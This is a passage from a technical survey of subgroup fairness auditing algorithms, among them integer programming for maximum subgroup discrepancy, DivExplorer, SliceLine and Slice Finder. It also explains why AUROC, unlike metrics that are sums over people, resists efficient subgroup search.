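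The score of 46.9 for women with more than five prior offences who did not reoffend is harder to explain. There were only 40 of these women, and 80% had a high-risk label, compared with 65% of the 309 equivalent men. Comparing the two rates directly gives a score of about 2. A score of 46.9 requires the model's typical predicted chance of a high-risk label to be below 25% for the women who received one. The men's results don't support a prediction that low, so the score probably reflects a poor fit at least as much as any bias against the women.

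Boxer and colleagues advise auditors to check the expected values and, if necessary, to use more flexible models or doubly robust estimation, which remains accurate if either of its two models is right. A quicker check is to compare the expected rate for any subgroup the scan reports with the actual rate among its counterparts, and to count the counterparts.

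## Exact search by integer programming and pattern mining

The regression auditor and the subset scans report the worst subgroup they find, which may not be the worst in the data. An exact search proves that no subgroup in the chosen class scores higher than the one it returns. Because the problem is NP-hard, any such search is probably very slow on some datasets, but on many real ones it finishes in seconds or minutes. Some exact searches use general-purpose integer programming solvers, and others use algorithms developed for finding frequent patterns in databases.

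### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare two sets of people by looking for the conjunction whose share differs most between them. In an audit, the two sets are the people a classifier $D$ accepts and the people it rejects. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is then

$$\max_{S}\ \bigl|\Pr[S\mid D=1]-\Pr[S\mid D=0]\bigr|$$

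In the running example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, black women make up none of the accepted people and half of the rejected ones. Their discrepancy is 0.5, and no conjunction has a larger one.

In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues proved that this measure always picks the same worst subgroup as the weighted gap. Let $b$ be the overall acceptance rate. Among accepted people, the subgroup's share is $\Pr[S, D=1]/b$, and among rejected people it is $(\Pr[S]-\Pr[S, D=1])/(1-b)$. Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

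$$\text{discrepancy of } S=\frac{\text{weighted gap of } S}{b\,(1-b)}$$

The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. For black women, the weighted gap is 0.125 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which gives 0.5 as before. The theorem also holds for halfspaces, but the classifier must accept some people and reject others, since otherwise the denominator is zero.

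The weighted gap and the discrepancy can have very different values. The lender from the earlier example accepts 10% of applicants overall and 40% of a subgroup that makes up 10% of applicants. The subgroup's weighted gap is 0.03, but its discrepancy is 0.33 because it contains 40% of the accepted applicants and 6.7% of the rejected ones. For this lender, a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap corresponds to a limit of 0.11 on the discrepancy, compared with 0.04 for a classifier that accepts half of all applicants.

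MSD offers another way to turn an audit into a prediction problem when the acceptance rate isn't one half. The auditor gives accepted and rejected people equal total weight and looks for the conjunction that best predicts the decision. Predicting acceptance only for members of the lender's subgroup is right for 40% of accepted applicants and 93.3% of rejected ones, an average of 66.7%. The rule that selects nobody no longer scores best, because it averages 50%.

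### The integer program

An integer program is a list of unknowns, some of which must be whole numbers, with a quantity to maximise and inequalities that the unknowns must satisfy. The program for MSD has two kinds of unknown:

- $u_j$ is 1 if the conjunction includes condition $j$, such as "sex = female", and 0 if it doesn't;
- $m_i$ is 1 if person $i$ belongs to the subgroup and 0 if not.

To find the subgroup most over-represented among $R$ rejected people compared with $A$ accepted people, the solver maximises

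$$\frac1R\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}} m_i-\frac1A\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} m_i$$

Three kinds of constraint make sure that the chosen conditions and the membership list agree and that the subgroup is large enough:

- $m_i \le 1-u_j$ for every condition $j$ that person $i$ fails, so failing one chosen condition excludes them;
- $m_i \ge 1-\sum u_j$, with the sum over the conditions that person $i$ fails, so someone who meets every chosen condition has to be a member;
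- $\sum m_i \ge 10$, so the subgroup has at least ten people.

The second constraint stops the solver from leaving out people who would lower the score. For example, a black man fails the conditions "female" and "white". If the conjunction includes neither, the constraint requires $m_i$ to be at least 1, so he counts as a member even though the classifier accepted him.

One more yes/no variable lets the program search for over-representation among accepted people at the same time. The solver can treat the $m_i$ as continuous variables, because the constraints force each one to be 0 or 1 once every $u_j$ is 0 or 1. The number of yes/no variables therefore depends on the number of conditions, typically a few dozen, not on the number of people.

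### How the solver proves its answer

The solver first allows fractions, so a conjunction can include "female" to degree 0.5 and a person can be half a member. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve. Every real conjunction is still allowed, so the best relaxed score is an upper bound on the score of any real conjunction.

If the bound is higher than the score of the best real subgroup found so far, the solver picks a condition and splits the problem into two branches, one that must include the condition and one that must leave it out. It computes a new bound for each branch and discards any branch whose bound is no higher than the best score found, along with every conjunction in it. When no branches remain, the highest-scoring subgroup found is the worst in the data.

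In the running example, the solver doesn't need to split once it has fixed the direction of the search. The highest possible score with fractions allowed is 0.5. Including "black", "white", "female" and "male" to degree 0.5 each achieves this score by making black women and white men half-members and excluding everyone else. Black women alone also score 0.5. The solver can stop once it finds them, because no conjunction can score higher.

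Bounds on real data are usually looser, and the solver may have to split many times. If it runs out of time, it can still report the best subgroup found and the highest bound among the remaining branches. The difference between the two shows how much worse the true worst subgroup could be, a figure the regression auditor does not provide.

### Ten census datasets

Němeček and colleagues tested the program on ten US census datasets with 4 to 14 protected attributes. Five compare Californians by outcome, such as those who earn more than $50,000 with those who earn less. The other five compare the populations of two states, such as Hawaii and Maine. None involves a trained classifier's decisions, but the search problem has the same form.

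The smallest dataset has 1,229 subgroups, and the datasets with 14 attributes have 5,772,124,799 each. The experiments used five sample sizes and five random seeds for each dataset, giving 250 runs of at most ten minutes each. The solver proved its answer optimal in all but 13 runs, which came from three datasets with many attributes and many people. It always found a larger discrepancy than Ripper and a simplified version of BRCG, two rule-learning programs that don't guarantee an optimal answer.

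The search is easier than one would expect with 5.8 billion subgroups. At a million subgroups per second, brute force would take 96 minutes. Most of the subgroups are also empty. With 14 attributes, each person belongs to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subgroups, since a subgroup either fixes each attribute at that person's value or ignores it. The 13,837 people in the Hawaii and Maine data therefore belong to at most 227 million different subgroups, so at least 96% of the 5.8 billion contain nobody.

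### Comparison with the regression auditor

In 2026, Němeček and colleagues compared integer programming with GerryFair, the regression auditor of Kearns and colleagues. They used samples of 50,000 people from the five Californian datasets and treated the true outcomes as the decisions, as if auditing a perfect classifier. They gave the solver 10,000 seconds, almost three hours, for each search.

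The solver proved its answers optimal for conjunctions. For halfspaces, which GerryFair uses, it didn't finish, but it consistently found subgroups with notably larger weighted gaps than GerryFair's. The solver often began from GerryFair's own subgroup, and in those cases it could only match or improve on GerryFair's result. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because any improvement is a disparity that GerryFair missed.

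Halfspaces are harder because the solver needs a yes/no variable for every person. The researchers ran the search twice, once to maximise the weighted gap and once to maximise the discrepancy. By their theorem, the same halfspace maximises both, but the two searches returned different results, so at least one failed to find it.

For conjunctions, five minutes was sometimes too short, but ten minutes gave the same results as the full time limit. The researchers also searched the complete datasets, with up to 378,817 people and a limit of 24 hours. For halfspaces, the typical search came within 2% of its final value in a few minutes, but nobody knows the worst halfspace for these data, so the final value may not be close to it. On the largest dataset, the solver took about 1.3 hours to beat GerryFair.

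The halfspaces were also much harder to read. In the data on travel time to work, the conjunction with the largest discrepancy was "female and white", while the corresponding halfspace was a weighted sum with 18 coefficients.

### Training with only the constraints that matter

The same search can help train a fair classifier. The obvious integer program would minimise the classifier's errors with one fairness constraint for each subgroup, but that could mean 56 million constraints. Němeček and colleagues add them only when needed:

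1. The solver looks for an accurate classifier without any fairness constraints.
2. Whenever it finds a candidate, a second search looks for a subgroup whose weighted gap in false positive rate exceeds the limit $\gamma$.
3. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup, rejects the candidate and continues.

This resembles the game between learner and auditor in Kearns and colleagues' method, but it produces a single classifier instead of a random mixture of many. It never needed more than 47 constraints, and it needed about ten on average on the dataset with 56 million conjunctions.

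The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people from each dataset and tested them on another 10,000. On one dataset, even an ordinary classifier met the usual limit of 0.01, so they used 0.005. The classifiers met the limit on the training data with a modest loss of accuracy. On the test data, their violations were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. On the dataset with 56 million conjunctions, GerryFair's classifier was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on its training data.

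The second search had only five minutes per candidate, and running out of time without finding a violation doesn't prove there is none. A regulator who wants a guarantee should therefore run a complete audit on the finished classifier.

The same subgroup is worst under both MSD and the weighted gap, but MSD is harder to limit during training because it depends on the numbers of accepted and rejected people, which change with every candidate classifier. Limiting it directly requires extra variables for each person, and the solver often failed to find a useful classifier in the four hours allowed.

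### Listing every subgroup above a minimum size

Pattern mining works more directly, by listing every subgroup that is large enough to matter. The technique became popular for analysing shopping baskets, where a retailer might want every combination of products that at least 1% of customers buy together. The search relies on the fact that adding a condition can't make a group larger. If women over 60 make up less than 1% of the data, so do women over 60 with a disability, and the search can skip every narrower subgroup of women over 60.

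Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis used this idea to build DivExplorer, which they describe in *Looking for Trouble*. The auditor chooses a minimum share of the data, and the program reports the gap for every conjunction that covers at least that share. For false positive rates, it marks each person as a false positive, a true negative or, if truly positive, irrelevant. It counts these marks while counting each subgroup's members, then computes the rate from the counts. The extra work takes less than 7% of the time needed to find the subgroups.

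Pastor and colleagues prove that the list is complete above the minimum size. They don't skip a subgroup because its gap is small, since a narrower subgroup may have a much larger one. Their results for COMPAS show how the false positive rate can move in either direction as conditions are added:

| Subgroup | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.8% |
| Black men | 15.0% |
| Black men with no prior offences | 9.7% |
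| Black men with more than 3 prior offences | 26.7% |
| Black men aged 25–45 with more than 3 prior offences | 30.8% |

These rates are much lower than those in the study by Boxer and colleagues, presumably because Pastor and colleagues count only COMPAS's top risk category as a positive prediction.

The minimum subgroup size can change which subgroup has the largest gap. With a minimum of 10% of defendants, it is the subgroup in the last row of the table, with a gap of 22 points. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) uses a minimum of 1.75%, or about 100 people. The largest gap is then for men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false positive rate is 68%, or 59 points above average. They make up about 2% of defendants, so a 10% minimum would exclude them.

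Dividing a numerical attribute into narrower bands has a similar effect. A group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a gap as large as the whole group's. In practice, narrower bands can still hide a disparity, because each part is smaller and may fall below the minimum size, although Pastor and colleagues conclude that this never happens.

A complete list of subgroups can be too long to read. For false positive rates in the Adult income data, DivExplorer found 4,534 subgroups that each had at least 5% of the people. The program can drop a subgroup if removing one of its conditions changes the gap by no more than a chosen amount. Setting that amount to 5 percentage points left 40 subgroups.

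### Optimistic estimates

When the auditor wants only the worst subgroup, the search can skip more subgroups by using an optimistic estimate, which is an upper bound on the score of every narrower subgroup inside a given one. If the estimate is no higher than the best score found so far, the search can skip all of those narrower subgroups.

For the weighted gap in error rate, the estimate is easy to derive. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong about person $i$ and 0 if it is right, and let $\bar e$ be the overall error rate among $n$ people. As in the cost-sensitive audit, the weighted gap is a sum with one term per member:

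$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,(\bar e_S-\bar e)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(e_i-\bar e)$$

Each error adds $1-\bar e$ to the sum and each correct decision subtracts $\bar e$. Every narrower subgroup $T$ consists of some of the members of $S$. The best it could possibly do is keep all the people who raise the sum and drop everyone else:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}(e_i-\bar e)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\max(0,\ e_i-\bar e)$$

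Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10% of 10,000 people, and a subgroup of 400 contains 60 errors. Its weighted gap is (60 − 40)/10,000 = 0.002. No subgroup within it can have a weighted gap above 60 × 0.9/10,000 = 0.0054. If the search has already found a gap of 0.006 elsewhere, it can skip all the subgroups within this one.

*Efficiently Discovering Locally Exceptional yet Globally Representative Subgroups* (2017) gives the same bound for any numerical outcome and notes that computing it takes one pass through the members. The bound may be too high, because there may be no rule that picks out exactly the people who raise the sum. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) explains that researchers accept this because finding the best subset that a rule can describe is as hard as the original search. A cruder bound is the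 subgroup's share of the population, since a gap can't exceed 1. For the 400 people, that bound is 0.04, which would rarely let the search skip anything.

For acceptance rates, only rejected people raise a subgroup's shortfall, and each adds $b/n$. In the running example, "black" has a weighted gap of zero, but its rejected members make up a quarter of the population. Its estimate is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the search continues to black women, whose weighted gap is 0.125. The estimates for "white", "male" and "female" are also 0.125, for both shortfalls and excesses, so no subgroup within them can have a larger weighted gap. The search can therefore stop, with its answer proved optimal, before evaluating black men, white men or white women. The regression auditor and the first start of the subset scan both found nothing in the same data.

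Searching inside the subgroup with the highest estimate first tends to find bad subgroups early, so the search can skip more of the others. An auditor who is short on time can also accept a subgroup that is guaranteed to score at least, say, 90% as high as the worst one, and skip any branch that couldn't beat the highest score found so far by more than that margin.

This kind of estimate doesn't work for the plain gap. Any subgroup with at least one error might contain a narrower subgroup with an error rate of 100%, so the bound is almost always at its maximum. This is why DivExplorer needs a minimum subgroup size. AUROC isn't a sum over individual people, so it needs different bounds.

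### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combined a minimum size with optimistic estimates to find the conjunctions on which a model makes the worst errors. They score a subgroup $S$ by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

The first part rewards a high error rate relative to the average, and the second penalises small subgroups. The auditor chooses $\alpha$ to balance the two. The whole population scores zero, and SliceLine reports only subgroups with positive scores.

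SliceLine bounds the score of "black women over 60" using the three broader groups "black women", "black people over 60" and "women over 60". The subgroup can't have more members than the smallest of these groups or more errors than the one with the fewest. SliceLine then calculates the highest possible score for any size between the minimum and that maximum.

In the earlier example of 400 people with 60 errors, let the minimum size be 100 and $\alpha$ be 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments. A narrower subgroup would score highest if it contained all 60 errors among only 100 people. Its error rate would be six times the average, and its score would be 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 99 = −0.2. Since even this score is negative, SliceLine skips every subgroup inside the 400.

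At this setting, the size penalty can hide subgroups that meet the minimum size. A subgroup with 1% of the data needs an error rate more than 6.2 times the average to get a positive score. When the average is 10%, the search would skip a subgroup of this size with a 60% error rate, which an auditor might not want. If the average is above 16%, a subgroup of this size can't get a positive score even if the model is always wrong on it.

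SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search the Adult data, which has 32,561 people and 14 attributes, for subgroups defined by up to three conditions. Even without a limit on the number of conditions, it took no more than 68 seconds. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, it searched up to six conditions in under 45 minutes using a cluster of computers.

In three other datasets, so many subgroups met the minimum size that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at three or four conditions. The results are exact up to that limit but don't cover subgroups defined by more conditions. Correlated attributes were a particular problem, because adding a condition that most members already meet hardly shrinks the group. Lowering the minimum size also made some searches more than ten times slower.

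### Why Slice Finder stops early

Slice Finder, an earlier tool, is designed not to search inside a subgroup it has already reported. It helps developers find large, easily described groups on which a model performs badly (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*). It compares each group's average loss (a measure of prediction error) with everyone else's, then divides the difference by the typical spread of individual losses to get an effect size.

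The tool starts with groups defined by a single condition. It reports a group if its effect size is above a threshold and the difference is statistically significant. It adds conditions only to the groups it doesn't report, and it stops when it has found as many groups as the user asked for.

Chung and colleagues show that this finds the broadest groups that are bad enough, which was their goal. But the worst subgroup may be inside one of them. Pastor and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 artificial records and ten yes/no attributes. They arranged the errors so that the classifier misclassified half of the records in which attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ were all 0, half of those in which they were all 1, and none of the rest.

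Fixing only $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ gives an error rate of about 25%, because half of those records have $c = 1$ and no errors. The overall rate is about 12.5%, and the difference was large enough for Slice Finder to report the group and stop. It returned all six such pairs and neither of the two triples. It found the triples only when the researchers raised the effect-size threshold to 1.65, which an auditor wouldn't know to do in advance. DivExplorer ranked the two triples first and took 4 seconds, compared with 18 for Slice Finder.

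The difference also affected what people concluded from the results. Pastor and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data in which they had marked everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge as a reoffender. They asked 35 computer science students, in four groups, to identify the affected subgroup. Of those who saw DivExplorer's output, 89% named at least one of the two conditions. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's output named only part of the rule, because the tool had reported each condition separately and stopped. The percentages are rough because each group had only about nine students, but the pattern fits the stopping rule.

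Chung and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses a decision tree to split the data into groups that don't overlap. If women and people over 60 are both badly served, it can report at most one of those groups in full. *AutoSlicer* (2022) searches similarly to the original Slice Finder. It skips all subgroups of any group it has already found significant or too small, so it can miss the same kind of subgroup.

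### Run times and small subgroups

The published run times come from different computers and different tasks. DivExplorer ran on a four-core desktop, while SliceLine's results on the Adult dataset come from a 56-core server.

| Method | Test | Time | Smallest subgroup allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program for MSD | ten census datasets, up to 5.8 billion conjunctions | under 10 minutes in 237 of 250 runs | 10 people |
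| DivExplorer | six datasets with 296 to 50,000 records | under 20 seconds on five, under 150 on the other | 1% of the data |
| SliceLine | Adult, no limit on conditions | at most 68 seconds | 1% of the data, or 32 people if that is more |
| Slice Finder | 50,000 artificial records, up to three conditions | 18 seconds | none, but it skips subgroups inside those it reports |

A minimum subgroup size of 1% is 10 people in the German Credit data, where DivExplorer was slowest, and 1.9 million rows in SliceLine's advertising data.

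How much unfairness a minimum subgroup size can hide also depends on the measure. For MSD, a minimum of ten people hardly restricts the search. In a sample of 500 accepted and 500 rejected people, a subgroup of nine has a discrepancy of at most 9/500 = 0.018, so it could be the worst only if the classifier were nearly fair to everyone else. Němeček and colleagues dropped the minimum altogether in the 2026 paper.

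The same arithmetic lets an auditor use DivExplorer's list to find the largest weighted gap. If a classifier accepts half of the population, a subgroup with less than 1% of the people has a weighted gap below 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. So if the largest weighted gap on the list is at least 0.005, no subgroup missing from the list can have a larger one. The plain gap has no such guarantee, because a subgroup just below the minimum size could have the largest gap.

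## Which metrics the algorithms support and why AUROC is not among them

Nearly every search described so far needs a score that is a sum of one term per person, at least once the auditor has fixed one other number. Each term is the amount by which including that person raises or lowers the score, whoever else is in the subgroup. The regression auditor of Kearns and colleagues uses these terms as costs. The subset scans add them up for each value of an attribute, the integer program uses them as the coefficients of the quantity it maximises, and an optimistic estimate adds up only the positive ones. AUROC compares people in pairs, so it has no such terms.

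The same distinction matters for decision trees. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, look for subgroups in which a model performs unusually well or badly. If the performance measure can be calculated for a single person, as squared error can, they fit an ordinary regression tree to everyone's values. AUROC can't be calculated for a single person, so they had to write a different algorithm for it.

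### Metrics that are sums

The weighted gaps in acceptance rates and error rates are, apart from the sign, sums of the costs that the regression auditor uses. An auditor can treat positive predictive value the same way. For example, a lender comparing repayment among accepted applicants keeps only those applicants and replaces the decision with repayment.

Average losses are also built from sums over individuals. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and log loss is a similar average that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, recommend both as additive companions to AUROC because the overall value of each is the size-weighted average of the groups' values. In an audit, each member of a group contributes their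 own loss minus the overall average.

The simpler of the two ways to score calibration compares a subgroup's average outcome with its average prediction, so each person contributes their outcome minus their prediction. The other is Bias Scan's likelihood ratio, which becomes a sum over people only when $q$, the factor by which the odds are wrong, is fixed. When scanning a classifier's scores for bias, Boxer and colleagues fix a shift $\mu$ instead. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds of a person's score minus the log-odds expected without bias, and $\sigma$ the spread of these differences. Each person then contributes $(2\mu\Delta_i-\mu^2)/(2\sigma^2)$.

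### Dividing by the size of the group

The plain gap isn't a sum of fixed contributions from each person, because it divides by the subgroup's size, so adding one person changes everyone's contribution. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) worked around the same problem for a different measure in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*.

They look for subgroups in which a model relies on some feature much more, or much less, than it does in the whole population. Explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP give each prediction a number for how much a feature contributed to it. The total of these numbers over a subgroup is a sum, but the average is not. Chang and colleagues therefore search one narrow range of sizes at a time. Within a range the denominator hardly changes, so the subgroup with the largest total also has nearly the largest average. At the end, the auditor divides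 the best total from each range by the size of its subgroup and keeps the largest result. (The paper's printed formula multiplies by the size instead, apparently by mistake.)

To keep subgroup size within a range, the algorithm adds a constant to every member's cost to discourage large subgroups, or subtracts one to discourage small ones. It adjusts the constant over many rounds. Each person still has a single cost, so the algorithm can use any solver for cost-sensitive classification.

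Of the two subgroups used earlier to compare gaps and weighted gaps, one has 1% of the population and a gap of 50 points, and the other has 30% and a gap of 5 points. Without a penalty, the larger subgroup has the higher total, 0.015 against 0.005. Subtracting a penalty of 10 points per member gives the smaller subgroup the higher total, 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.004 against 0.30 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.015.

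If a fixed amount is subtracted for each member, a subgroup's total is positive exactly when its gap exceeds that amount. An auditor can therefore test for gaps above any chosen level with a single search, although a minimum size is still necessary to keep the search from returning one-person subgroups. The same method works for any metric that divides one sum by another. The F-score, for example, is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is below a level $t$ exactly when $(2-2t)TP - t(FP+FN)$ is negative, so each true positive contributes $2-2t$ to the sum and each error contributes $-t$.

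In their experiments, Chang and colleagues used five size ranges, from 1–5% of the population up to 20–25%. Subgroup sizes in the lowest range can differ fivefold, so the subgroup with the largest total there may not have the largest average. They kept the subgroups from every round and reported the one with the biggest disparity. In about half of the cases, that disparity was bigger than any they found with a single attribute.

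A feature's importance can differ between subgroups without a large difference in errors. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences mattered much more to a model's predictions for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. The model's accuracy in that subgroup was only about 1% lower than overall, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher.

Chang and colleagues also tried using the coefficient of a feature in a regression fitted to the subgroup alone. No penalty term can turn this measure into a sum, so they replaced the cost-sensitive solver with a gradient method, which finds only a local optimum.

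### Methods against metrics

In the table below, "yes" means that the method's designers offer the metric. "Adaptable" means that an auditor can get it by restricting the data or changing each person's term, without modifying the search.

| Metric | Form of the score | Regression auditor | Bias Scan | Conditional Bias Scan | Integer program | Pattern mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | sum | yes | adaptable | adaptable | yes | adaptable |
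| False positive and false negative rates | sum over one true class | yes | adaptable | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive predictive value | sum over positive decisions | adaptable | adaptable | yes | adaptable | adaptable |
| Calibration | sum, or sum once $q$ is fixed | adaptable | yes | yes | adaptable | adaptable |
| Average loss | sum | adaptable | adaptable | adaptable | adaptable | yes |
| AUROC | sum over pairs | no | no | no | no | no |

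Pattern mining comes closest to handling AUROC, because a program that lists subgroups can calculate any metric for each one. But the existing rules for skipping subgroups don't work for AUROC, so Siegl and colleagues had to derive new ones for SubROC.

The gap in the last row matters because AUROC is among the most widely used classifier metrics, especially in medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and lists AUROC as essential to report, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities. The journal version is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025). A hospital that follows this advice will have an AUROC for its model and will want to know which patients it is lowest for.

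### AUROC as a sum over pairs

Let $P$ be the truly positive people, $N$ the truly negative people, and $m_i$ equal 1 if person $i$ belongs to the subgroup $S$ and 0 if not. For a positive person with score $s_i$ and a negative one with score $s_j$, let $\phi(s_i,s_j)$ be 1 if the positive person's score is higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N} m_i m_j\,\phi(s_i,s_j)}{\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N} m_i m_j}$$

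The denominator of a subgroup's AUROC is the number of positive–negative pairs in the subgroup, and the numerator is the number of those pairs ranked in the right order. Both contain the product $m_i m_j$, because a pair counts only if both people are members.

A person's effect on a subgroup's AUROC depends on who else is in it, so an auditor can't assign each person a fixed contribution before the search starts. Of the four loan applicants from the introduction, A (score 0.9) and C (0.4) repay, while B (0.6) and D (0.2) default. Adding C to a subgroup of A and B lowers its AUROC from 1 to 0.5, because C ranks below B. Adding C to a subgroup of A and D leaves the AUROC at 1, because C ranks above D.

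If the auditor fixes the numbers of positive and negative members in the subgroup, AUROC's denominator becomes constant, but its numerator still contains a product for every positive-negative pair. With 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative people, that is 25 million products. Comparing AUROC with a target level $t$ doesn't remove the pairs either, because AUROC is below $t$ exactly when the sum of $\phi-t$ over all pairs in the subgroup is negative.

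*Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* explains that AUROC is linear over pairs of people but not over individual people, and describes it as closer to linear than the F-score. For a subgroup search, however, the F-score is closer to linear, because a charge turns it into a sum over people but does not do the same for AUROC.

### Two groups at 0, their union at 0.81

An error rate in a combined group always lies between the rates in its parts, because it is their weighted average. AUROC doesn't behave like this. Suppose group A has nine positives with scores of 0.80 and one negative with a score of 0.85, while group B has one positive at 0.15 and nine negatives at 0.20. In each group, every positive ranks below every negative, so both have an AUROC of 0, the worst possible value. Here are the pairs in the right order when the groups are combined:

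| | A's one negative (0.85) | B's nine negatives (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| A's nine positives (0.80) | 0 of 9 | 81 of 81 |
| B's one positive (0.15) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 |

The union has 81 of its 100 pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.81. All 81 are pairs across the two groups, which neither group's own AUROC includes. Other metrics, with a decision threshold of 0.5, stay within the range of the parts:

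| Metric | Group A | Group B | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| AUROC | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The Brier score shows nothing unusual in either group, so it is no replacement for AUROC, however convenient its form.

Sudjianto and Liu write the overall AUROC as a weighted sum of $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ over all groups $i$ and $j$, where $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ is the probability that a random positive from group $i$ outranks a random negative from group $j$. Each weight is the share of all positive-negative pairs that have their positive in group $i$ and their negative in group $j$. In the example, the weights are 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09, and only the value with weight 0.81 is above zero. Sudjianto and Liu note that the overall AUROC cannot be computed from the groups' own AUROCs alone.

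The union can also have a lower AUROC than either group. Subtracting every score in the example from 1 gives each group an AUROC of 1 and the union an AUROC of 0.19. An auditor who found perfect ranking in both groups would have no reason to suspect a problem in the union. Conversely, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that scores with an overall AUROC of 0.5, the level expected from guessing, may still separate positives from negatives within subgroups.

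Checking pairs of groups isn't enough either, as Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* One of their constructions has three groups, each half positive, and two scores. The first score ranks people by group, then by outcome within each group. Its AUROC is 1 in each group and at least 0.75 in any mix of two groups, but 0.67 in an equal mix of all three. The second score has an AUROC of 0.71 in every group and every mix, so it is worse than the first in each group and every mix of two, but better in the equal mix of all three. The same can happen with any larger number of groups.

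It is less clear how often such reversals happen in practice. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers on four sets of questions. In 239 comparisons, the same method had the higher AUROC on all four sets, but in 66 of these the other method had the higher AUROC for some mix of the sets. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers replaced each score with its rank within its own question set, which suggests that comparisons across sets caused them. But the reversals also depended on how answers were marked. Of 62 reversals found in one half of the data, only 13 held up in the other half under all three ways of marking. The researchers also made 18 comparisons between four scores for detecting an image classifier's mistakes on distorted photographs. In 15 of them, the same score won on all four families of distortion and in every mix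 of the families.

### Choosing the values of one attribute

The subset scan relies on quickly finding the best set of values for one attribute. At a fixed $q$, each value either raises the score or doesn't, regardless of which other values the subgroup includes, so the scan needs to check at most $2n-1$ sets for an attribute with $n$ values. With AUROC, this step becomes a quadratic problem.

Let $x_v$ be 1 if the subgroup includes value $v$ and 0 if not, and let $P_v$ and $N_v$ be the numbers of positive and negative people with that value. Let $W_{uv}$ be the number of pairs in the right order, with ties as half, when the positive person has value $u$ and the negative person has value $v$. The subgroup's AUROC is below $t$ exactly when

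$$\sum_u\sum_v\bigl(W_{uv}-t\,P_uN_v\bigr)\,x_u x_v<0$$

The auditor could treat the terms with $u=v$ as before, since each depends on only one value, but each of the other terms depends on two values at once.

Suppose groups A and B from the last example are two values of one attribute, and the auditor looks for an AUROC below 0.5. A contributes 0 − 0.5 × 9 = −4.5, and so does B. The interval algorithm's rule includes both because both are negative, and their total should be −9. But the pairs across the two groups add 81 − 0.5 × 82 = 40, so the true total is +31. The rule has picked the union, which has an AUROC of 0.81, when either value alone would have had an AUROC of 0. No range of $t$ can determine whether A should be included, because the answer depends on whether B is included.

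Minimising such a sum is NP-hard when an arbitrary matrix replaces $W_{uv}-tP_uN_v$. This general problem includes splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. But AUROC matrices aren't arbitrary, because all their entries come from one ranking of the same people, so the general result alone doesn't show that the auditor's problem is hard.

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove a similar result, that it is coNP-hard to decide whether one score's AUROC is at least as high as another's for every mix of groups. This rules out a polynomial-time method unless P equals NP. As part of the proof, they show that the difference between two scores' AUROCs can produce any symmetric matrix of rational numbers, up to scale. Their theorem does not directly apply to an auditor choosing values, because their problem compares two scores and lets each group have any share of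 the population. The auditor has one score and must either include a value completely or leave it out.

Being unable to use the interval algorithm hardly matters for an attribute with few values. An auditor can try all 31 non-empty sets of five age bands. But an attribute with 20 values has more than a million sets, and the scan repeats this search for every attribute and every restart.

### One class, or few positives

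Apart from the search problem, AUROC is awkward to measure in small subgroups because it is undefined when everyone in the subgroup has the same outcome. If 5% of people are positive, a random subgroup of 20 has no positives 36% of the time. Siegl and colleagues skip such subgroups, so an AUROC audit gives no result for a group in which, for instance, no patient has yet developed the disease.

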